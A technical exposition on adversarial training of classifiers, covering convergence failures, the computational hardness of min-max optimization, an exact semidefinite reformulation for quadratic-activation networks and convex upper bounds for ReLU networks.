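Alternating between adversary and learner can fail even for linear classifiers, where the worst perturbation has a closed form. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied a version in which each side responds optimally to the other's last move. The adversary applies the worst perturbation for the current weights, and the learner then fully retrains on the perturbed data, using hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights.

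Balcan and colleagues call an input feature non-robust if its average in each class has absolute value at most ε. Suppose a feature averages 0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class, with ε = 0.25. If the classifier gives it a positive weight, the adversary shifts the positive class's average down to −0.15 and the negative class's up to 0.15. The averages have now switched signs, so the retrained classifier gives the feature a zero or negative weight. If the weight is negative, the adversary reverses the shift, the averages become 0.35 and −0.35, and the next classifier gives the feature a zero or positive weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if there are enough non-robust features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, under some further conditions on the data.

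The game between learner and adversary still has a saddle point. The adversary shifts each non-robust feature just far enough to make its average zero in both classes, and uses its full budget on the robust features. The learner's best response is then to put no weight on the non-robust features. The adversary gains nothing by shifting those features further, so neither side can improve. Every saddle point has the same learner weights, but Balcan and colleagues show that alternating best responses may never reach those weights.

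This theorem is less damaging to ordinary adversarial training than it may look, because the ordinary method takes one small step against each new attack instead of retraining fully. For a linear classifier, the robust loss is convex, so these steps approach its lowest value if their size shrinks suitably. Feng and Paudice's later convergence result for robust logistic loss supports this. The difficulty comes from alternating between attacks and full retraining, which Balcan and colleagues themselves recommend replacing by substituting the closed-form perturbation into the objective and minimising the result directly.

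### Stopping short of the lowest loss

Descent on a non-convex function can also stop short of the global minimum, even with a perfect inner search. One example is a one-neuron network f(x) = a·max(0, u·x) trained on the single point x = 1 with label y = +1 and ε = 0.25. With a = u = 2, the lowest output the adversary can force is 2 × 2 × 0.75 = 3, so the robust hinge loss is zero. With a = 1 and u = −1, the neuron is off for every input between 0.75 and 1.25, so the output is 0 and the loss is 1. Small changes to the weights don't affect either value, so the gradient is zero and training stays there.

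Liu and colleagues examined how the adversary changes the loss as a function of the weights. Even if the original loss is smooth, the robust loss can have kinks where the worst perturbation changes abruptly. In one of their examples, the loss is ln(1 + e^(θx)) with input x = 1. When the perturbation budget ε is 0.6, the slope of the robust loss at θ = 0 jumps from 0.2 on the left to 0.8 on the right. When ε is 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so θ = 0 minimizes the robust loss and the optimal classifier ignores its input. Liu and colleagues prove that the same thing happens to linear classifiers with three or more classes once the budget is large enough, so a global optimum can be worthless as a classifier.

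The kinks also weaken what one can prove about stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. Its gradients tend to zero when the loss is smooth and there is no adversary. For adversarial training, Liu and colleagues could only bound how often the gradient exceeds a threshold proportional to ε. An upper bound does not prove that the gradients stay large, but their CIFAR-10 experiments suggest that they do. Near the end of training, the gradient was almost zero without an adversary and larger for larger budgets. At the start, however, large budgets gave small gradients, and the weights stayed near their initial values for longer. Some runs ended with a constant classifier.

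They also moved trained weights slightly in opposite directions and compared the resulting adversarial perturbations. The perturbations hardly changed along a random direction but changed dramatically along the direction in which the robust loss curves most, as one would expect near a kink. All these measurements used PGD perturbations rather than exact worst-case ones.

Liu and colleagues started training with a perturbation budget of zero and raised it gradually to the target. On MNIST this reduced the average robust error from 8.58% to 6.64% under the training attack, and from 19.58% to 16.78% under the Square attack. The architecture and final budget were the same, so training with a constant budget had missed better weights. These are test errors, however, so they do not strictly show that the robust loss on the training data was lower. Liu and colleagues also cite evidence from pruning,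 which removes weights from a trained network. Pruning a large robust network can produce a small robust one, but adversarial training of a small network from scratch with a constant budget often fails to find comparable weights.

Mądry and colleagues were more optimistic, concluding that they were reliably solving the min-max problem because the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. A falling loss shows that the weights are improving, but not how much lower the loss could go. The exception is a robust loss near zero, which is near the global minimum because cross-entropy cannot be negative. Liu and colleagues cite work in which large enough networks reach almost 0% robust error on their training data, but those figures come from attacks, which can only underestimate the robust loss. Convergence proofs for very wide networks provide some theoretical support for the optimistic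 view, but they rely on their own assumptions.

### How hard the general problem is

There is evidence that no efficient algorithm can avoid all these failures in the general min-max problem. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies pairs of points, one chosen by each side, from which neither side can gain more than a small tolerance by moving alone within a given distance. When that distance spans the whole allowed region, such a pair is an approximate saddle point. The paper proves that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size.

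When the distance is small enough relative to the tolerance and the curvature of the function, a suitable pair always exists, but finding one is still PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. Its defining problem, End-of-the-Line, uses a huge network of nodes joined by arrows, where each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Two small programs compute a node's successor and predecessor. One known node has an arrow out but none in. The path from that node must end somewhere because there are finitely many nodes, and the task is to find that end, or the start or end of any other path.

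Following the arrows one at a time always works, but if 100-bit strings name the nodes, there are about 10³⁰ nodes. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for End-of-the-Line, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Computing Nash equilibria of ordinary games is also PPAD-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any of these problems. PPAD-hardness is somewhat weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, because a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve PPAD problems quickly, but the reverse is not known to hold.

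Local solutions are much easier to find in ordinary minimisation than in min-max optimisation. Each gradient step on a smooth function lowers its value by at least some fixed amount until the gradient is small. The value cannot fall below its minimum, so the number of steps is limited. Simultaneous descent and ascent has no such steadily falling quantity, because descent lowers the same value that ascent raises, and the steps can cycle. Daskalakis and colleagues also proved unconditionally that, on some functions, any method using only function values and gradients needs a number of evaluations exponential in the number of variables to find an approximate local min-max solution.

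An earlier proof that min-max optimization is PPAD-hard used joint constraints, under which the moves open to one side depend on what the other has chosen. This limits its relevance to robust training, where the perturbation set around an input is the same whatever the weights are. In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each side chooses freely from its own set, even if every variable ranges from 0 to 1. In their construction, any solution of the min-max problem yields a solution to one of two problems already known to be PPAD-hard.

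There are two good objections to applying these theorems to adversarial training. First, the theorems concern worst-case functions, specified by arbitrary circuits that compute the function and its gradient, and nobody has shown that the robust loss of a real network on real images resembles the functions in the proofs. Second, Bernasconi and Castiglioni's solutions are fixed points of gradient descent-ascent, where neither side can improve to first order, whereas robust training seeks weights that minimise φ. For the loss (θ − δ)², those fixed points include (1, 1), where the robust loss is at its highest. The cycling argument also does not apply to a method that can evaluate and descend φ exactly, because successful descent lowers φ.

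Minimising φ is also hard for other reasons. For a ReLU network, checking whether any allowed perturbation causes an error is NP-complete. Robust training also includes ordinary training as the special case ε = 0, and finding the best weights for a two-layer ReLU network is already NP-hard in general, for squared loss among others. A method that solved every robust training problem would therefore solve these NP-hard problems too. This argument applies directly to the minimisers of φ and to actual networks, although the hard datasets are still artificial.

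Robust training can be hard in the worst case and still have guarantees in special cases. For example, robust training of a linear classifier with hinge loss is also a min-max problem, but a linear program solves it exactly. If the usual assumptions about complexity are right, the hardness results rule out an efficient method that is guaranteed to find a global optimum for every network and dataset. Any theorem that guarantees a global optimum in reasonable time therefore has to restrict the network or the data, or replace the robust loss with something easier to minimise.

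## An exact global optimum for networks with quadratic activations

For one kind of non-linear network, a computer can find weights that provably minimise a robust training objective. Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024) proved this in *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*. Their networks have one hidden layer, whose neurons apply a quadratic function instead of a ReLU. The loss is still non-convex in the weights and non-concave in the perturbation, so the shortcut for linear classifiers does not work. They instead use convex reformulation, which means constructing a convex problem with the same optimal value as the original and turning its solution back into weights.

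### The training problem

The network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ σ(uⱼ·x), with σ(t) = at² + bt + c

The numbers a, b and c are fixed before training. Each hidden weight vector uⱼ must have Euclidean length 1, while the output weights αⱼ can be any real numbers. There are two classes, and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget of ε. The worst margin on example i is

wᵢ = min over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of yᵢ f(xᵢ + δ)

and training solves

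min over u, α of (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − wᵢ) + β Σⱼ |αⱼ|

The first term is the robust hinge loss, and the second is an ℓ1 penalty on the output weights, with strength β chosen in advance. The theorem also covers other convex losses that never increase as a margin increases, such as logistic loss.

A quadratic can approximate a ReLU over a limited range. *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts* (Bartan and Pilanci, 2021) uses 0.09t² + 0.5t + 0.47, which stays within about half a unit of the ReLU for t between −5 and 5. But a two-layer network of such neurons computes a quadratic polynomial of its input, no matter how many neurons it has. The boundary between the two classes is therefore a surface such as an ellipsoid or a hyperboloid. A ReLU network can have far more complicated boundaries, so the best quadratic network may be a poor classifier by comparison.

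### Replacing the weights with matrices

The output is non-convex in the weights because αⱼ multiplies a quadratic function of uⱼ. But multiplying out the formula shows that the weights affect the output only through three sums, Σ αⱼuⱼuⱼᵀ, Σ αⱼuⱼ and Σ αⱼ, in which it is linear. Bartan and Pilanci used this linearity to train quadratic networks to a global optimum without an adversary, and Kuelbs and colleagues built on their method.

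The method packs the sums into two symmetric matrices with d + 1 rows and columns, where d is the number of inputs. One matrix describes the neurons with positive output weights:

Z = Σ αⱼ (uⱼ, 1)(uⱼ, 1)ᵀ, over the neurons with αⱼ > 0

The other, Z′, is the same sum over the neurons with negative output weights, using |αⱼ| in place of αⱼ. Let Z₁ be the top-left d × d block of Z, Z₂ the column beside it, and Z₄ the bottom-right entry. Then

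f(x) = a xᵀ(Z₁ − Z₁′)x + b (Z₂ − Z₂′)·x + c (Z₄ − Z₄′)

and the penalty is β(Z₄ + Z₄′).

For example, a network with one input, a = b = 1 and c = 0.5 can compute f(x) = 0.75σ(x) − 1.75σ(−x), which simplifies to −x² + 2.5x − 0.5. All four entries of Z are 0.75, while Z′ has 1.75 on the diagonal and −1.75 off it. The penalty is 2.5β.

The convex problem optimizes over Z and Z′ directly, with only two requirements for each. The matrix must be positive semidefinite, meaning vᵀZv is at least zero for every vector v, and the diagonal entries of Z₁ must add up to Z₄ because the hidden weight vectors have unit length. Averaging two matrices that meet these requirements gives another that does, so the allowed set is convex. A problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and positive semidefinite matrix variables is a semidefinite program, which standard algorithms can solve to any chosen accuracy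 in polynomial time.

Convexity alone would not have made the problem easy to solve. Prakhya and Yurtsever (2026), in *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting*, give a convex problem with the same optimal value as training a deep linear network, but its solutions must lie in a set of matrices that is hard to optimise over in general. Classical methods already solve that training problem, so Prakhya and Yurtsever are interested in its structure. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) gives an exact convex form for networks whose weights take only a few discrete values, but acknowledges that this does not make exact training possible in polynomial time. In both cases, the difficulty of the original problem remains in the constraints that define the convex set.

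### Finding the worst perturbation exactly

The robust problem also needs the worst margin for every training example. With the weights fixed, the margin after a perturbation is a quadratic function of δ:

yᵢ f(xᵢ + δ) = δᵀQδ + g·δ + h

Here Q = yᵢa(Z₁ − Z₁′), g = yᵢ(2a(Z₁ − Z₁′)xᵢ + b(Z₂ − Z₂′)), and h is the clean margin yᵢf(xᵢ). The adversary minimises this function over a ball of radius ε. The function may curve downwards in some directions, so a gradient-based search can stop at a local minimum.

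The S-procedure, a classical theorem about pairs of quadratic functions, avoids the search. Let q(δ) be the margin above and let ε be positive. Then q(δ) ≥ w everywhere in the ball if and only if some number λ ≥ 0 satisfies

q(δ) − w + λ(‖δ‖² − ε²) ≥ 0 for every δ, inside the ball or outside it

If a suitable λ exists, the bound w is true. Inside the ball, ‖δ‖² − ε² is zero or negative, so the term with λ cannot raise the left-hand side, and q(δ) − w must be at least zero without it. Surprisingly, a suitable λ also exists whenever the bound w is true, even if q is not convex.

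The example network gives the input x = 1 an output of 1, which is correct if the label is +1. With ε = 1, the margin after a perturbation is

q(δ) = 1 + 0.5δ − δ², with |δ| ≤ 1

This curve opens downward, so its minimum on the interval is at one of the ends. There, q(1) = 0.5 and q(−1) = −0.5, so the worst margin is −0.5 and the adversary can cause an error.

The multiplier λ = 1.25 certifies the minimum:

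q(δ) + 1.25(δ² − 1) = 0.25δ² + 0.5δ − 0.25 = 0.25(δ + 1)² − 0.5

The right-hand side is never below −0.5, so neither is q(δ) when |δ| ≤ 1. With λ = 2, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −1.0625, which is true but loose. With λ = 1, it gives no bound, because the δ² terms cancel and leave a straight line. The best λ gives exactly the true minimum.

A quadratic function is non-negative everywhere exactly when a certain matrix is positive semidefinite. The condition on λ therefore becomes

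[λI + Q, g/2; gᵀ/2, h − w − λε²] ⪰ 0

where I is the identity matrix, the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks, and ⪰ 0 means positive semidefinite. In the example, with w = −0.5 and λ = 1.25, all four entries are 0.25, and the matrix passes. If w is any higher, no λ makes it pass.

The entries of this matrix are linear in Z, Z′, λ and w. Kuelbs and colleagues can therefore add one such condition per training example, each with its own λᵢ and wᵢ, and the problem remains a semidefinite program. Solving it finds the weights and certifies the worst margins together. This does not use a gradient computed at one perturbation, so the failure of the Danskin corollary does not affect it. The conditions only force wᵢ to be at most the true worst margin, but this does not change the optimal loss, because raising wᵢ to the true value never increases the loss.

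### Why the two optimal values agree

The program might still have a lower optimal value than the training problem, because it allows every pair of matrices with the right properties, including any that cannot be built from a network. Replacing vectors with matrices often creates such a gap. For example, Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, has a well-known semidefinite version whose optimal value often differs from the true one.

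Kuelbs and colleagues first use duality to prove that the program's optimal value is a lower bound for the training problem. With the hidden weights fixed, the rest of the training problem is convex, and its dual is a maximisation problem with one constraint per neuron, which keeps a quadratic function of uⱼ between −β and β. They then impose this constraint for every unit vector u, whether or not the network has a neuron with those weights. Extra constraints cannot raise a maximum, so the result is a lower bound that holds for all hidden weights at once. A second version of the S-procedure, for vectors of length exactly 1, turns these infinitely many constraints into two matrix inequalities. The dual of the resulting problem is the semidefinite program.

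The lower bound also follows directly, because a network of any width gives a pair Z and Z′ that the program allows, with the same worst margins and the same penalty. The program's minimum therefore cannot exceed any network's objective.

The other half of the proof shows that some network attains this value. It uses a procedure that Bartan and Pilanci call neural decomposition, applied separately to the optimal matrices Z\* and Z′\*:

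1. Write the matrix as a sum of terms ppᵀ, using its eigenvectors. Split each vector p into its first d entries, r, and its last entry, s. The vector corresponds to a neuron only if ‖r‖ = |s|.
2. The condition on the diagonal makes the differences ‖r‖² − s² add up to zero. If one vector has a positive difference, another must have a negative one.
3. Replace those two vectors with two weighted combinations of them, chosen so that the first has a difference of zero and the sum of the two terms ppᵀ stays the same. Solving a quadratic equation gives the weights.
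4. Set the first combination aside and repeat with the rest until every vector has a difference of zero. Each one then gives a neuron with hidden weights r/s and an output weight of s², or −s² if it came from Z′\*.

Suppose d = 1 and Z\* is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with differences of 1 and −1, so neither corresponds to a neuron. Combining them gives (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, both of which correspond to neurons. These neurons have hidden weights of 1 and −1, and each has an output weight of 1/2.

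The recovered network has the same output function and penalty as the matrices, so its objective equals the lower bound and it is a global optimum. It needs rank Z\* + rank Z′\* neurons, where the rank is the number of terms in step 1, so the theorem requires the width m to be at least this sum. Neither rank can exceed d + 1, so 2(d + 1) neurons are always enough. A wider network can match this optimum by setting its extra output weights to zero, but it cannot do better, because the lower bound holds for every width.

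### What the proof depends on

This argument depends on the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 ball is a single quadratic constraint, ‖δ‖² ≤ ε², whereas an ℓ∞ box needs one for each coordinate. *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts* notes in its journal manuscript that replacing vectors with matrices is not exact in general for quadratic problems with more than two quadratic constraints.

The result is unlikely to extend to ℓ∞ budgets, even with a cleverer proof. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) studies classifiers that output the sign of a quadratic polynomial. It proves that, under ℓ∞ perturbations, finding such a classifier with a robust error of at most, say, 20% is computationally hard even when one with zero robust error exists. Without an adversary, the same task takes polynomial time. The paper also gives an efficient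 algorithm for ℓ∞ perturbations, but its guarantee applies only to a budget smaller than the original by a factor that grows like √(log d).

The penalty matters just as much. Most practitioners use weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squares of all the weights. Bartan and Pilanci prove that this makes training NP-hard for the activation t² when β is close to zero, even without an adversary. With this activation, multiplying uⱼ by k and dividing αⱼ by k² leaves the output unchanged, so training will pick the k with the smallest penalty. A neuron's penalty is then proportional to |A|^(2/3), where A is its output weight once uⱼ has been rescaled to length 1. Splitting a weight of 1 equally between two neurons multiplies the penalty by 2 × 0.5^(2/3), or about 1.26. Weight decay therefore favours networks with few neurons, and the search for them is combinatorial. Under the ℓ1 penalty,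 splitting a weight doesn't increase the penalty. Penalising the cubes of the weights is equivalent to the ℓ1 penalty for this activation, so it is tractable too.

The optimal network has the lowest robust loss of all quadratic networks whose output weights have absolute values summing to no more than its own. Any such network with a lower robust loss would also have a lower penalised objective. A network with a larger sum may have a lower robust loss, because the objective penalises that sum.

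A program that can be solved in polynomial time can still take a long time to solve. Here, each training example adds a matrix inequality with d + 1 rows, where d is the number of inputs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 inputs each, so the program would need 50,000 of these matrices, each with about 4.7 million distinct entries. Kuelbs and colleagues say that solving the program takes a lot of computation, and for images they used quadratic neurons only to replace the final layers of a network that was already trained.

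### Experiments on two small datasets

Kuelbs and colleagues tested the full method on two classification datasets, Wisconsin Breast Cancer (malignant or benign samples, described by nine cell measurements) and Ionosphere (radar returns, described by 34 measurements). They solved the semidefinite program to a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and compared the resulting network with a quadratic network trained by Bartan and Pilanci's program, which does not account for an adversary. They then attacked the test examples with FGSM, a one-step method, limiting the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbations.

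| Dataset | Attack size | Robust training | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | none | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| | 0.5 | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| | 0.6 | 82.9% | 67.9% |
| | 0.7 | 82.1% | 44.3% |
| | 0.8 | 78.6% | 27.9% |
| | 0.9 | 76.4% | 15.0% |
| Ionosphere | none | 80.3% | 83.1% |
| | 0.05 | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| | 0.10 | 76.1% | 71.8% |
| | 0.15 | 73.2% | 62.0% |
| | 0.20 | 71.8% | 57.8% |
| | 0.25 | 64.8% | 52.1% |

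The gain on the cancer data is large, but it appears only at attack sizes above 0.5. The Ionosphere results are weaker. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 71 examples, so the gap at the largest attack would be nine examples. A classifier that always predicts the larger class would score about 64% on Ionosphere and 65% on the cancer data under any attack, since those are the larger classes' shares of the full datasets. The robust network beats this baseline modestly on the cancer data at an attack size of 0.9 and barely on Ionosphere at 0.25.

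The theorem guarantees, up to the solver's tolerance, the lowest penalised ℓ2 robust hinge loss on the training examples. It does not cover any of the accuracies in the table, which were measured on new examples under ℓ∞ attacks. FGSM can miss the worst perturbation, so the true ℓ∞ robust accuracy may be lower. The two norms differ substantially here. Changing nine measurements by 0.9 each moves a point a Euclidean distance of 2.7, and on this dataset the network stopped distinguishing the classes when the training budget exceeded 2.3.

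The table also doesn't show that reaching the global optimum helps. Both networks are global optima of their own objectives, so the difference between them comes from adding the adversary. The relevant comparison would have been with a quadratic network trained with PGD. The closest evidence comes from Bartan and Pilanci, who trained quadratic networks without an adversary on 100 synthetic examples with ten inputs. Stochastic gradient descent ended in local minima in some runs, while the semidefinite program found the global optimum in much less time.

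Kuelbs and colleagues also varied the training budget ε on the cancer data, with β = 0.01. As ε rose from 0 to about 1.5, accuracy under an FGSM attack of size 0.8 increased, and so did the average distance from correctly classified test points to the class boundary. Clean accuracy stayed above 99%. The distances are exact, because the S-procedure can also compute the distance from a point to the boundary of a quadratic network. The same calculation could have given the exact ℓ2 robust accuracy on the test set without running an attack.

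Above ε = 2.3, the network predicted the majority class for every input. Kuelbs and colleagues explain that the perturbation sets of training points from different classes overlap at these values, so no classifier can label every point in both sets correctly. With enough overlaps, they explain, predicting the majority class everywhere gives the lowest loss. Because the program had found the global optimum, this useless classifier was the one that minimised the objective, as in the linear cases that Liu and colleagues analysed.

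### Convex methods for other models

Researchers have found exact convex reformulations for training many other networks without an adversary. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) lists feedforward networks, convolutional networks and transformers among them. The closest recent results on robustness give weaker guarantees than the result for quadratic activations.

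The exact method depends on the quadratic form, which kernel machines usually lack. A kernel machine scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. The score is linear in the weights, so a convex loss gives a robust loss that is also convex in them, which should make training easier than for a quadratic network. But the similarities are usually complicated functions of the input, and no S-procedure finds the worst perturbation. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, therefore minimise an approximation to the robust loss, which is convex for two classes but non-convex for more.

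In *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) train two-layer ReLU networks with a penalty on how fast the output can change with the input, instead of using an adversary. They start from a trained network and fix its output weights and which training points switch each neuron on. Finding the best network under those restrictions is a convex problem, and the solution is never worse than the starting network on the penalised objective. Repeating the procedure never raises the objective, but a different choice of output weights or switching patterns might still give a better network.

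## A global optimum of an upper bound for ReLU networks

Ordinary training of two-layer ReLU networks, like that of quadratic ones, can be rewritten exactly as a convex problem. With an adversary, the convex problem for ReLU networks gives only an upper bound on the lowest robust loss. A solver can find the global optimum of this convex problem, but the network it returns may be far from the best one.

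### Training without an adversary

Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, start from the network f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ max(0, uⱼ·x), where x includes a constant input of 1 if the neurons have biases. They minimise a convex loss plus weight decay, (β/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²). The problem is non-convex because each ReLU has a kink and each output weight multiplies a vector of hidden weights.

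Activation patterns remove the kinks. If we know which training points switch a neuron on, its output on the training data is linear in its weights. Let dᵢₖ be 1 if pattern i has the neuron on at example k, and 0 if it has the neuron off. A neuron with weights u has pattern i if

(2dᵢₖ − 1) xₖ·u ≥ 0 for every example k

The bracket is +1 or −1, so these are linear constraints on u. There are finitely many patterns, so the method lists them all and gives each one its own weights.

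To remove the product, the method merges the two kinds of weight into one vector, v = αu for neurons with positive output weights and w = |α|u for those with negative ones. Many pairs (u, α) give the same v, and weight decay favours the pair with ‖u‖ = α. If v = 4 in one dimension, the pair u = 2 and α = 2 has a penalty of 4β, while u = 1 and α = 4 has a penalty of 8.5β. The lowest penalty for any v is β‖v‖. The training problem becomes

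min over v, w of (1/n) Σₖ ℓ(Σᵢ dᵢₖ xₖ·(vᵢ − wᵢ), yₖ) + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖₂ + ‖wᵢ‖₂)

with the linear constraints above on every vᵢ and wᵢ. This problem is convex.

The convex problem has the same optimal value as the original problem. Any solution of the convex problem gives a network with the same objective, by setting u = v/√‖v‖ and α = √‖v‖ for each non-zero v, and likewise for each w with a minus sign on α. Conversely, if a network has several neurons with the same pattern and the same sign of output weight, adding their vectors gives one neuron with the same pattern and the same total output on the training data. The penalty does not rise, because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. The two optimal values are therefore equal even with weight decay, although weight decay makes the quadratic problem NP-hard. The network must be wide enough to hold one neuron for each non-zero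 vector, and some optimal solution always needs at most n + 1 neurons.

The difficulty is the number of patterns. If the training inputs span r dimensions (the rank of the data), there are at most

2 [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)]

patterns, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For points on a line and neurons with biases, r = 2 and the formula gives 2n. The points −1, 0 and 1, for example, have six patterns: a neuron can be on at none of them, all of them, the leftmost one or two, or the rightmost one or two. But 1,000 examples spanning ten dimensions can have about 5 × 10²¹ patterns.

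With a standard solver, the running time grows as d³r³(n/r)^(3r). For a fixed rank r, this is polynomial in the number of examples n, and Pilanci and Ergen describe their method as the first polynomial-time algorithm to train non-trivial networks with a guarantee of global optimality. The running time is exponential in the rank, however, and they note that no algorithm can avoid this unless P = NP, even for networks with two neurons.

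### Adding the adversary

A perturbation can switch a neuron on or off, and the convex formula then gives the wrong output. An example is the earlier network f(x) = max(0, x) + 3·max(0, −x) − 1 at x = 0.1, with label −1 and ε = 0.5. Keeping the activation pattern from x = 0.1 gives a highest output of −0.4 over the perturbation set and a hinge loss of 0.6. The true highest output is 0.2, and the true loss is 1.2. Minimising the formula over all weights would therefore favour networks whose loss it underestimates.

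Bai and colleagues avoid this by requiring every neuron to keep its activation pattern under every allowed perturbation of the training points. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the constraint on vᵢ becomes

(2dᵢₖ − 1)(xₖ + δ)·vᵢ ≥ 0 for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The left side is linear in δ, so its lowest value follows as it did for a linear classifier, and the constraint simplifies to

(2dᵢₖ − 1) xₖ·vᵢ ≥ ε‖vᵢ‖₁

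The same applies to wᵢ. Each neuron is now either on or off throughout the perturbation set of xₖ, so within that set the network is a linear classifier with weights

θₖ = Σᵢ dᵢₖ (vᵢ − wᵢ)

Its worst margin is yₖ xₖ·θₖ − ε‖θₖ‖₁. Putting this into the hinge loss gives the robust program:

min over v, w of (1/n) Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ xₖ·θₖ + ε‖θₖ‖₁) + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖₂ + ‖wᵢ‖₂)

subject to the constraints on every vᵢ and wᵢ. If the last input is the constant 1, the adversary cannot change it, and the ℓ1 norms leave out its weight. The objective is convex because θₖ is linear in v and w, and the constraints are convex because each requires a linear function to be at least as large as a norm. Bai and colleagues derive similar programs for logistic and squared loss. For hinge loss they also cover other norms, whereas the exact method for quadratic networks needs an ℓ2 budget.

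Every solution that meets the constraints corresponds to a network, and the program's objective equals that network's robust loss plus weight decay. If the original network is wide enough, the program's minimum is therefore at least the minimum of the original robust problem, which is the upper bound that Bai and colleagues prove. Conversely, merging neurons as before turns any network that meets the constraints into a solution of the program that is no worse. The program therefore finds the best network among those whose neurons never switch on or off inside a training point's perturbation set, and it gives that network's exact robust loss on the training data without running an attack.

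When ε = 0, the constraints are those of ordinary training and the result is exact. *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (Bai, Gautam and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, adds that the gap between the two problems shrinks as ε approaches zero, but does not bound the gap for larger ε.

### How loose the bound can be

A small example shows that the gap can be large. The inputs are single numbers, the neurons have biases, the weight decay is negligible and ε = 0.4. The training set has 32 points. Ten points at 1, ten at −1, one at 0.5 and one at −0.5 are labelled positive, and ten points at 0 are labelled negative.

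The perturbation sets overlap and cover the interval from −1.4 to 1.4, so no neuron may switch inside it. Every network the program allows is therefore a straight line, sx + b, on that interval. The data are symmetric about 0, so a slope of s gives the same robust loss as a slope of −s, and by convexity a slope of 0 is at least as good as either. The best constant is b = 1, which classifies every point as positive and has a loss of 2 on each of the ten negative points, for a total of 20.

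A better network is

f(x) = max(−1, 10|x| − 5)

which needs two neurons that switch at 0.4 and −0.4, plus a constant of −1. It outputs −1 between −0.4 and 0.4, and at least 1 beyond 0.6 on either side. Its only losses come from the two points at 0.5 and −0.5, which the adversary can move to where the output is −1.

| Training points | Perturbation sets | Total loss, program's optimum | Total loss, better network |
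|---|---|---|---|
| 20 positive at ±1 | 0.6 to 1.4, and its mirror image | 0 | 0 |
| 10 negative at 0 | −0.4 to 0.4 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 positive at ±0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9, and its mirror image | 0 | 4 |
| All 32 | −1.4 to 1.4 | 20 | 4 |

No network can have a robust loss below 4. The positive point at 0.5 and a negative point at 0 can both move to 0.2, where their hinge losses add up to at least 2 whatever the network outputs there. The positive point at −0.5 and a second negative point can likewise both move to −0.2. The program's global optimum is therefore five times the lowest robust loss, and its robust error is 10/32 instead of 2/32.

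The points at 0.5 and −0.5, two of the 32, cause the whole gap. Without them, neurons could switch between 0.4 and 0.6 on either side of 0, and the program would find the better network, with a total loss of 0. A budget of 0.1 would also remove the gap, because it would leave space between the perturbation sets at 0 and those at ±0.5 where neurons could switch.

When a network has more inputs, each neuron switches along a flat surface that extends through the whole input space, and this surface cannot intersect the perturbation set of any training point. Each new training point adds constraints, so a larger dataset shrinks the class of networks that the program can choose from, although more data would normally justify a more flexible network.

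### Sampling the patterns

The robust program has at least as many patterns as the ordinary one, since Bai and colleagues include patterns that appear only after a perturbation. No non-zero neuron can use these extra patterns, because a neuron that keeps its pattern under every perturbation already has it on the unperturbed data. Even without them, there are usually too many patterns to list, so Bai and colleagues draw random weight vectors, record their patterns on the training data, and solve the program with only those patterns. Leaving out patterns cannot lower the minimum, so the result is still an upper bound, though it may be looser.

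Bai and colleagues prove that, for any ψ and ξ between 0 and 1, if the sample contains at least (n + 1)/(ψξ) − 1 patterns, then with probability at least 1 − ξ, the chance that one more random pattern would lower the loss is at most ψ. They acknowledge that this does not directly bound the gap to the full program, but argue that the gap should not be too large. This argument is weak because the theorem limits how often a new pattern helps, not how much. A random neuron is rarely active on one of two nearby training points and inactive on the other, so a pattern that the best network needs may take many draws to find.

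They tested the ordinary version on 40 random points with two inputs, running it 15 times for each number of patterns, from 4 to 2,048. With more than 128 patterns, the loss hardly varied between runs, and adding patterns did not lower it much. For 128 patterns, the theorem guarantees only ψξ ≈ 0.318, which could mean, for example, 44% confidence that the next pattern has at most a 56% chance of helping.

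Bai and colleagues compare the 128 patterns with a theoretical maximum of 11,239, a figure from a loose approximation. The sum given earlier puts the maximum at 80 patterns for 40 points with two inputs, or 1,562 if the neurons have biases. The experiment therefore sampled a substantial share of the patterns, which is impossible with high-dimensional data.

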